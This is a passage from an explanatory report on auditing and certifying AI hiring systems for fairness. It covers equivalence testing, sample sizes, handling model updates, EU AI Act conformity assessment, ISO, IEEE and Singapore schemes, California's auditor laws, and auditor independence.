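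*Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that auditors also report how the client chose and paid them, what access and resources they had, and what would make their findings obsolete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that a report should state the auditor's reservations and allow another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. Companies may want to keep some of this confidential, but the entries in the table reveal little about how the model works.

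### Why finding no bias is not enough

A small audit can easily miss a real gap, so failing to find a statistically significant one doesn't show that a model is fair. In a very large audit, such as one with 50,000 men and 50,000 women, a gap of 0.01 is statistically significant, though a regulator might think it too small to matter.

An equivalence test deals with both problems by presuming that the gap is too large and requiring the data to show otherwise. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, note that drug researchers already use this approach to show that a test drug is equivalent to a reference drug. For a hiring model, it works as follows:

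1. Before the test, the regulator sets a tolerance, such as 0.05.
2. The auditor measures the gap and calculates a 90% confidence interval.
3. If the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the model passes. If the whole interval lies outside that range, the model fails. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information".

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because a gap can be too large in only one direction at a time. A model with a true gap of 0.05 or more therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing. Huang and Hooker, who use the same three verdicts, argue that the burden of proof belongs with the firm because it controls the system. By contrast, Tang and colleagues' tests start from the assumption that the gap is within the tolerance, so the absence of a flag is not enough to certify a model.

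The auditor also wants an acceptable model to have a good chance of passing, which statisticians call the power of the test. Suppose the résumé model selects about half of each group, its true gap is 0.02, and the auditor wants 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.25 + 0.25)/(0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,440.

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk of a wrong pass and the 0.842 to 80% power. Each 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no decision with a 50% selection rate. The denominator contains the distance between the true gap and the tolerance. With samples of this size, the interval extends about 0.02 on either side of the observed gap, so the model passes if the observed gap is below about 0.03.

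The sample size depends heavily on how close the model is to the limit:

| True gap | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,713 |
| 0.02 | 3,440 |
| 0.03 | 7,730 |
| 0.04 | 30,900 |

The figure for a true gap of zero comes from a slightly different formula in Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a tool for planning clinical trials. With 200 people per group, a model would not pass even if the observed gap were exactly zero, because the interval would run from −0.08 to 0.08. A provider whose model is close to the limit may find it cheaper to reduce the gap than to collect enough data to certify the model as it is.

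### Small groups

When one group is much larger than the other, an audit still needs about 1,720 people from the smaller one. If that group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample would need about 88,000 applicants. A retailer with 5,000 applicants a year would take more than 17 years to collect that many, and would have replaced the model long before then.

The auditor could accept a wider tolerance instead. With only 100 people from the small group, the tolerance would have to be about 0.15 for an acceptable model to have a reasonable chance of passing. But that would permit selection rates of 50% and 35%, an impact ratio of 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. Better statistics help only a little. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a Bayesian test that gives usable but wide intervals for small groups. If a model selected 10 of 20 people,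 for example, the group's true selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

Certifying many groups together is even harder. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent comparisons, it has an 11% chance of passing all ten.

Anterior, whose software helps US health insurers decide whether to approve treatments, tested its own system for bias. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compares the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. The researchers allowed error rates to differ between groups by up to five percentage points. The system stayed within that limit for sex, age and socioeconomic status. But the records stated the patient's race in only 920 cases, and the researchers called the result for race inconclusive.

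In the simplest comparison, the interval for race ran from −4.8 to 3.7 points, just within the tolerance. When Selvaraj and colleagues adjusted for the insurer's rules and other patient characteristics, every interval crossed a limit. A less careful company could have published the simple comparison as a pass, so the auditor should choose the method before seeing the results. The study also combined all non-white patients into one group, so even a clear pass would have provided little evidence about Black or Asian patients separately.

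An accurate certificate would list such groups as uncertified. The auditor could test the model on as many invented applicants from these groups as needed, but could certify only how it reacts to names or other signals of group membership.

### Outcomes, processes and people

A certificate about outcomes, like the one in the table, describes what a system did, so an auditor can issue one even for an opaque model. But the result applies only to the version tested and to applicants similar to those in the audit.

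A certificate can instead cover a company's process. It might state that the company tests every new version for bias, keeps the results, and has a manager with the power to stop a release. That statement can stay true through many updates, but it doesn't show that any particular version is fair. Amsterdam's careful process didn't prevent bias in its welfare model, though it helped the city discover the problem.

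Without a certificate, outsiders would struggle to check a process. *AI Certification* (2021) uses the term "Potemkin attributes" for properties that only insiders can observe, such as whether a company tested its system rigorously before release. Outsiders can often check an outcome more easily, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with face-analysis services.

Other certificates cover people. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a survey of seven existing or proposed programmes, including Elements of AI, a Finnish civics course. A certificate of competence can show that an auditor knows how to run an equivalence test, but a well-trained engineer can build a biased model without realising it. A sound process and skilled staff cannot replace a test of an opaque model's outcomes. They matter mainly between tests, when someone has to notice that the model or its applicants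 have changed.

### Criterion audits

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) combines outcomes and process in a "criterion audit". An independent auditor decides whether a system meets each requirement on a list derived from a law or standard. The criteria and at least some of the results must be public, the auditors must have standardised training and accreditation, and the audit's purpose must be to check compliance or provide assurance.

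The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns what the system does and how the company uses it.
2. The company submits evidence that it meets each criterion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report showing which criteria the system met, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate stating whether it passed.

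Lam and colleagues wrote criteria for New York's law that cover the analysis of selection rates, the company's governance and its risk assessment. Findings in one area can inform the others. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the published impact ratio reflects who appears on that page.

In this version of the audit, the company does the testing and the auditor reviews it. Lam and colleagues argue that this keeps auditors from judging their own work. But the auditor then depends on the company's evidence, which is a serious weakness if the company might give false answers. The framework also allows auditors to run some of the tests themselves, which could reduce this risk. Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits, though they discuss the framework's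 weaknesses at length.

One of those weaknesses is opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion, a known problem in financial auditing. Equivalence tests don't prevent it. If a model's true gap is exactly 0.05, each honestly run test has a 5% chance of passing it, so if five auditors test it on separate samples, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass it. Companies should therefore have to register each audit before it starts, and the certificate should state the number of attempts.

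Financial auditors have four standard types of opinion, including a disclaimer, in which they explain why they are giving no opinion. Lam and colleagues point out that AI auditing has no widely accepted equivalent. A finding of "insufficient information" could serve the same purpose as a disclaimer, as long as a company could not advertise it as a pass.

Matus and Veale (2022), in *Certification Systems for Machine Learning*, prefer sustainability labels as a model for certifying AI. A device that ignores a networking standard may fail to connect, so its maker has a reason to comply. But a hiring tool works as well without a fairness certificate, much as coffee tastes the same whether or not the growers were paid fairly, so the pressure to get certified has to come from buyers or the law. Sustainability schemes also have to follow a product through several companies, and an AI certificate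 may have to do the same when one firm trains a model, another adapts it and a third uses it.

### Certifying a general-purpose model

A general-purpose language model has no selection rate until someone gives it applicants, instructions and a cut-off. Its bias can also depend on the instructions, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added details about an employer. A provider therefore can't certify that the model will treat men and women equally in every use.

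*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) proposes auditing whole classes of models, because the models in a class may have similar biases. The study asked models from five providers to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. In all 16 runs of the main comparison, the models favoured founders from elite universities such as Harvard. Education is not a protected attribute, but the same approach could identify biases related to sex or race. But the size of the preference varied fivefold, from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations. An audit of a class can therefore show employers which biases to test for, but it can't certify that a particular model's bias is below a limit.

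A provider could certify a standard hiring product built on the model, with a fixed prompt and a stated range of jobs and cut-offs. An employer who rewrote the prompt would lose the certificate's protection. Even an employer who left it unchanged would need to check selection rates among its own applicants, who might differ from those in the test. The provider could still certify narrower claims about the general-purpose model, such as the model's results on a fixed set of paired résumés, or a commitment to keep the same version available for a year.

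### When the model changes

That commitment would be valuable, because an employer may not control which model it is using. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and tried to repeat the audit a year later. Two had been retired, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the first test. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, showed a different overall pattern of preferences on the same prompts. Its preference for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, though the evidence for that change was weaker than for the overall one. The study can't show whether OpenAI changed the model or only how the model ran.

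Sometimes the change is documented but easy to miss. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then less than two months old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An employer with a certificate for version 3.7 would have started using a different model without changing anything. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and recommends labeling every response with the version that produced it. Employers can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on their own computers and deciding when to update it.

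A certificate therefore needs more than an expiry date. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calls for a review of the evidence when its validity period ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. For the retailer, such changes would include a new model version, prompt or cut-off.

A full test after every change would be impractical for a system that changes weekly. With 3,440 people in each of two groups, it would take almost 360,000 applicants a year. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes a check that needs fewer cases. The provider declares which cases an update should affect, then runs the old and new versions side by side on other cases to see whether any outputs change. The check doesn't require knowing the right answers. If the update had changed 2% of those outputs, the chance of seeing no changes in 149 cases would be just under 5%.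 A version that lets the operator check continuously needs 451 cases.

Such a small change could still matter for fairness. Suppose half the applicants are women, and an update changes 2% of all decisions, each time rejecting a woman the old version would have selected. The women's selection rate would fall by four percentage points, which could widen the gap between men and women from 0.02 to 0.06. The provider should therefore count changed decisions separately for each group and in each direction.

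Small changes can also accumulate. If each weekly update widened the gap by 0.002, the gap would grow by more than 0.10 in a year. The auditor should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally certified, as well as with the previous week's. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes a way to limit the total risk of wrongly approving an update across a series, and a record that lets outsiders recalculate each verdict. With safeguards like these, an auditor could certify a series of versions without testing each one from scratch, as long as the use and the applicants stayed much the same.

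### Does a certificate legitimise unfair systems?

Some critics worry that certificates will make bad systems look respectable. Hartmann and colleagues warn that companies may audit only the measures on which they perform well. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, found that the design of a standard can lend credibility to audits that arguably comply with it but don't achieve what its creators intended. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, says that unfounded certificates can also undermine trust in trustworthy ones.

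Even an accurate certificate could mislead. A welfare model that wrongly flagged 20% of people in every group would earn a certificate of equal treatment, and a city might use it to dismiss objections to investigating so many blameless people. Stating the limits on the certificate may not help much. Huang and Hooker cite research by Rhue in which people kept relying on an emotion-recognition system's biased scores after being told about its fairness limitations.

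Companies will make claims about fairness whether or not certificates exist, and a specific certificate at least gives critics something to check. If a retailer says its gap is below 0.05, a journalist or a rejected applicant's lawyer can ask for the data and challenge the result. A demanding standard can also give companies a reason to improve their systems, because they would otherwise have to tell customers that they failed or never applied.

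This reply is convincing only if auditors can refuse and withdraw certificates, and if the public can see when they do. A regulator should also decide whether a use is acceptable before anyone certifies a system's fairness in that use. And a certificate shouldn't prevent a rejected applicant from suing for discrimination, because the auditor compared average selection rates and never examined how the model treated that person.

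## Which certification schemes exist, and who checks the auditors?

As of December 2026, some schemes certify how a company manages its AI, and others let a provider declare its own product compliant. No major scheme certifies that a hiring model's gap between men and women is below a stated limit. California's new laws cover the auditors rather than the AI systems.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who decides | Fairness requirement | Legal effect |
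|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, hiring | One system | The provider | Look for bias and reduce it; no numerical limit | Compulsory from December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, biometrics | One system | The provider or an outside body | The same | Compulsory from December 2, 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | A certification body | Assess effects on people; no numerical limit | Voluntary |
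| IEEE CertifAIEd | Usually one system | Assessors authorised by IEEE | Criteria on bias; no general numerical limit | Voluntary |
| AI Verify, Singapore | One system | The company testing itself | Report fairness measures; no pass mark | Voluntary |
| California's SB 813 | Auditors | A state agency | None specific to bias | Voluntary; courts can consider an audit as evidence |
| New York City's hiring law | One tool | An independent auditor | Publish impact ratios; no minimum | Compulsory |

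### How a hiring system passes in the EU

Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk under the AI Act. It appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that also includes credit scoring and some biometric systems. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

For hiring systems, the provider does this alone. The European Commission's *Article 43* page, which sets out the rules on conformity assessment, involves a notified body only for biometric systems among the uses in Annex III. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* gives the procedure for everyone else:

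1. The provider checks that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation and judges whether the system meets the requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.
3. It checks that the way it developed the system, and its plan for monitoring it, match the documentation.

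The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The process does not require anyone outside the company to query the model.

A provider can also decide that a tool in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk because it does only a minor task. The provider has to document its reasons and register the tool, and the authorities can ask to see the document. The European Union confirmed this when it amended the Act in July 2026. In New York, employers can decide in private that the city's law doesn't apply to them. The EU exception is unlikely to help the provider of a résumé-ranking tool, because systems that profile people always count as high-risk.

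### What the Act requires on bias

Article 10 of the Act requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. Providers must also test the system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and document how they measured any potentially discriminatory effects.

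The Act therefore requires thresholds but leaves the provider to choose them. Suppose two providers' models each select 50% of men and 42% of women, a gap of 0.08. The provider that set a tolerance of 0.05 has to reduce the gap, while the one that set 0.10 can declare its model compliant. A regulator might later decide that 0.10 was inappropriate for hiring, but the Act gives no figure to judge it against.

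Public bodies that enforce equality law can at least check the technical documentation. They can request it through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale, which the European Union expects to respond without undue delay. A provider that breaks the rules on high-risk systems can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But rejected applicants have no general right to read the documentation, so they would struggle to spot a lenient threshold.

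Providers must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. The 2026 amendments dropped a plan for a compulsory template for this monitoring, and the Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary one. Employers' duties include monitoring the system and telling the provider about serious problems. This division of work could make bias harder to monitor, because the provider knows the model but the employer usually holds the data on who applied and who got the job.

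### When an outside body takes part

A provider of biometric systems can assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or EU common specifications. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European Commission has officially recognised as a way of meeting the law. If there are no harmonised standards or common specifications, the provider must use a notified body. A provider of hiring systems assesses itself even then, without a recognised standard to use.

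Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can also obtain the training and test data. It can demand white-box access, meaning access to the trained model and its parameters, only if every other reasonable way of checking has failed. This is closer to Cen and Alur's position than to that of Casper and colleagues.

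If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44* limits the certificate to four years for systems in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the body later finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline, according to the text of the Act reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. The provider can appeal the decision.

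Facchini found that a commercial language model may be gone within a year, so four years is a long time for a system built on one. A hiring provider's own declaration doesn't expire, although the provider has to keep it up to date.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other uses in Annex III. It must first consider how well self-assessment protects people's rights and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Until it makes that change, no hiring system can receive a notified body's certificate under the Act.

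### Which changes require a new assessment

A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

Suppose a provider's documentation states that its model will retrain every month on recruiters' latest decisions, and that the gap in selection rates will stay below 0.05. Monthly updates within that limit need no new assessment. If an update raises the gap to 0.08, the model has gone beyond the planned changes, and the provider probably has to assess it again. But a provider that described its plans vaguely, or set a limit of 0.15, could change its model much more without a new assessment. How well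 people are protected from later changes therefore depends on the quality of the first assessment.

An employer also takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. Many employers who write their own screening prompts may not realise that this could make them providers.

### The new dates

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It explained that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

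Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on sale before December 2, 2027 comes under the rules only if the provider substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption applies to a type and model of system, so a provider that sold its hiring tool to one customer in November 2027 could sell the same tool to hundreds of other private employers in 2030 without ever assessing it under the Act.

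This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone. If a provider found in 2029 that an exempt model was biased and could fix it only by redesigning it, the fix would bring the whole system under the Act. Discrimination law would still apply to employers using the unfixed model, so they would have a reason to press for the fix. Few providers of AI software can avoid major changes for long, and the exemption will probably matter most for older, simpler models.

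### The European standard on bias

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting a standard on bias, prEN 18283, to help providers comply with the Act. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the German standards institute's catalogue, shows that the project began in November 2024 and lists a draft dated November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and from design choices, such as which algorithm to use.

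In its summary of the standard, DIN mentions requirements for assessing and treating bias, but no numerical limit. It says the standard includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This could leave companies considerable room to decide what counts as bias. For example, if a provider's specification required equal true-positive rates but set no requirement for selection rates, an impact ratio of 0.6 might not count as unwanted.

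Draft standards normally go through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the vote if the enquiry went well, and that comments from the enquiry would be left for the next edition. They called this an exceptional and temporary measure. An objection to the definition of unwanted bias might therefore have no effect until the second edition.

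Even a finished standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A related standard on quality management, EN 18286, is further along. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that voting closed in June 2026, but lists the standard as unpublished and not harmonised.

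*Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, questions whether it is feasible and legitimate for standards bodies to do this work, and whether the process can protect fundamental rights. Choosing between equal selection rates and equal error rates is as much a political decision as a technical one, and engineers on a committee have no particular authority to make it. But a standard that avoids the choice leaves it to each provider, which is hardly more democratic. As a reasonable compromise, the standard could require providers to state and justify their metric and tolerance, and legislators could set limits for particular uses.

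### ISO, IEEE and Singapore

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. A certification body reviews the organisation's documents, interviews staff and checks that they follow the procedures. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller check each year.

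The standard sets no fairness limit, so a certified company could still sell a biased model. Suppose its ranking tool selected women at 0.6 times the rate of men. An auditor would check whether the company had assessed the risk, recorded its decision and followed its own plan. If the company had concluded that differences in experience justified the ratio, the auditor might question the reasoning but could not cite a limit in the standard to overrule it. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's products.

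IEEE, an engineers' association, has a standard specifically on bias, IEEE 7003-2024. Developers who follow it keep a record, called a bias profile, of whom the system affects, how well the data represent those people, and what the developers did about any bias. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard describes a process and sets no maximum gap between groups. IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, is closer to a product certificate, because its assessors judge a system against criteria on bias, privacy, transparency and accountability. A hiring company would still have to justify its own measure of bias.

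In 2022, Singapore's government released AI Verify, a testing framework with free software that a company runs on its own model. The company supplies test data with the true outcomes, chooses the protected attributes, and gets a report with fairness measures such as the difference in error rates between groups. The report can be more informative about a model's behaviour than an ISO certificate. But the framework has no pass mark, doesn't require an independent check of the data, and doesn't guarantee that a system is free of bias.

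There is no central register of fairness certificates, so nobody knows how many systems hold one. Counting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates wouldn't give that number, because they are issued to organisations, and one organisation may run hundreds of models. AI Verify produces reports rather than certificates.

### California's two laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes them as a framework for independent audits, but neither law requires any company to have its AI audited.

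The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a status for expert auditors called an independent verification organisation. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for granting this status and procedures for revoking it. Auditors will have to show that they can assess an AI system's risks, employ people with enough technical skill, and manage conflicts of interest. The law doesn't mention bias or discrimination, although an auditor could include them among the risks.

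According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the law would have created a commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for complying with the law and a stricter one for exceeding it. The final law has no commission and only calls for working groups to help identify standards, so it establishes who may call themselves an expert auditor but not what a system has to achieve.

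The second law creates a public registry. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open the registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who only calculates a model's impact ratio might argue that this tests outcomes, not controls, and stay off the registry.

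Registered auditors must give the client a signed report that describes the results, the basis for them, and any gaps in the evidence or access. They must keep their records for at least ten years. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report, so a rejected applicant may never see it.

Other recent American proposals for compulsory audits mostly concern catastrophic risks. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It does not cover hiring software companies that are not among these developers. But a California bill, AB 1018, would require independent audits of systems used for important decisions about people. The Assembly committee listed it as pending in July 2026.

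### Does a certificate protect its holder in court?

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of a California bill would have protected developers of certified AI systems in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. If the system was certified at the time, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A jury can consider the audit, but can also decide that it was too small, too old or about the wrong population.

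California's employment discrimination rules take a similar approach. Since October 2025, they have treated bias testing as relevant evidence, including its quality, how recent it was, and how the employer responded to the results. An audit can therefore count against an employer who found a large gap and ignored it.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered companies more protection. As passed, it required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, and presumed that a company had done so if it carried out the act's duties. A company that discovered and corrected a violation could also defend itself by showing that it followed ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act. Lawmakers later postponed its start from February to June 2026 to allow time to revise it.

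A voluntary certificate gives no general immunity from discrimination claims. Workday announced in June 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it is still defending itself against Derek Mobley's lawsuit. The certificate covers how Workday manages AI, while the lawsuit is about whether its software disadvantages older applicants. Complying with the EU's AI Act also doesn't stop an applicant from suing under European discrimination law.

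In the United States, the federal government has made disparate-impact claims less of a threat. After President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close most such complaints by the end of that September. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its rules against disparate impact in federally funded programmes. But Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and a presidential order can't repeal it. Individuals can still sue, as Mobley did, and states can enforce their own laws. Even so, employers may see less reason to pay for an audit when a federal investigation is unlikely.

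### Who pays the auditor

In most of these schemes, the company being assessed chooses and pays the auditor. The AI Act lets a provider pick any notified body designated for its type of system. SB 813 allows auditors to charge market rates to the companies they assess, but bans fees that depend on the result.

That ban removes only the most obvious conflict of interest. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 a year and clients usually stay for five years. An auditor who fails a client in the first year keeps that year's fee but may lose $200,000 in later fees. A reputation for strictness could also put off other clients. Even an honest auditor can feel this pressure when deciding whether a borderline result is acceptable.

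AB 1405 deals with several other conflicts:

- Auditors can't take on a client if they have a financial or personal interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such an interest by itself.
- They can't audit a system or process that they materially helped to design or run.
- They can't assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client on the subject of the audit.
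- Their staff can't seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.

An earlier version of AB 1405 also banned auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped this ban, so an auditor can apply for a job with the client immediately after signing a favourable report.

### Who checks the auditor

A common way to check auditors is accreditation, in which a separate organisation tests whether an auditor is competent and independent. For ISO/IEC 42001, national accreditation bodies can review a certification body's staff and methods and watch it conduct audits. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, specifies what a certification body needs to know about AI. Some certificates come from unaccredited bodies, so a buyer has to check whether the issuer is accredited.

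The EU controls notified bodies more tightly. National authorities designate them for particular types of AI, using a list of codes that the EU added to the Act in 2026. Some codes cover regulated products, some cover biometric systems and some cover the underlying technology. Biometrics is the only Annex III use with its own codes, so the EU isn't currently developing official assessors who specialise in hiring or credit. If the Commission later wanted outside assessment of hiring systems, it would first have to find qualified assessors.

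California's registry is much weaker than accreditation. Auditors submit a description of their services, any certifications they hold and a standard operating procedure, from which they can remove trade secrets. AB 1405 requires them to use competent staff, but doesn't require the agency to test anyone before registering them. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor who broke the rules, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

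Relying on complaints worked badly in New York City, which received almost none. In California, the people a biased system harms may not know that an audit took place. An auditor's own employees are better placed to report misconduct, and the registry's most useful safeguard may prove to be AB 1405's rule that auditors cannot stop them from reporting it or punish them for doing so.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence standards if they follow their profession's rules, and the agency refers complaints about them to the California Board of Accountancy. Accountants have long experience of independence rules and can lose their licences, so they have more to lose than a new auditing firm. But an accountancy licence doesn't show that someone can measure equalized odds or design a paired test. The board will need specialists to judge whether an accountant has audited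 a model competently.

### Assigned and publicly funded auditors

A regulator could remove much of the commercial pressure by choosing the auditor itself and paying from a common fund. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

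This is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt audits, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. A bias audit is also harder to repeat than a pollution measurement, because the second auditor needs the same version of the model and the same applicants' data. Laws that make auditors keep their records, as California's does, would help.

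Even occasional repeat audits could deter auditors from distorting results. If an auditor distorts the results of ten audits a year and a regulator repeats a random 10% of all audits, the chance that the regulator picks at least one of those ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The deterrent works only if an auditor caught this way stands to lose its registration or accreditation.

Some AI companies support a version of common funding. The Assembly committee cites a 2026 proposal in which the AI developer Anthropic suggests that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. The proposal concerns catastrophic risks from advanced models, but audits of hiring software involve the same conflict of interest, and a levy on every provider could fund both kinds of evaluation.

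The EU already uses public assessors in a few cases. Under the European Commission text, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities intend to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment. The 2026 amendments also make the Commission responsible for outside assessments of certain systems built on a company's own general-purpose model. Public assessors have no client to please, but they can lack money and skill, as New York's agency did.

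### The objection about fragmented standards

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed SB 813 because it would add to a growing patchwork of state rules. According to the Assembly committee, TechNet pointed to a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that companies could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices".

Different states' fairness requirements could be incompatible. In the earlier hiring example, selecting enough women to satisfy the four-fifths rule made the predictive values unequal. If one state required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and another required equal predictive values, the provider in that example could not use the same model and cut-offs in both.

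But such a conflict arises only if states set pass marks. A company can report an impact ratio to one state and predictive values to another without contradiction, and the final SB 813 sets no pass mark. For now, fragmentation mainly creates extra paperwork. To limit this, the law directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits companies have already had done for similar purposes.

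The California Chamber of Commerce objected instead to the registry. At a hearing on AB 1405, its representative called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's work, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a registry without standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to audited financial statements and called the registry a good first step. The Alliance for Secure AI, another supporter, told the Assembly committee that the lack of rules on testing and testers becomes harder to defend as AI grows more capable.

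The Chamber is right that standards are missing, and the EU delayed its own rules partly for that reason. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only where suitable ones exist, so a registered auditor could still choose a poor method. But waiting for standards also has risks. New York had no registry, and one auditor there tested a hiring tool with randomly generated scores. California's law might not have prevented that audit, but if the law had applied, the auditor would have had to register, explain the basis for the results in a signed report, and risk removal for leaving out the limitations.
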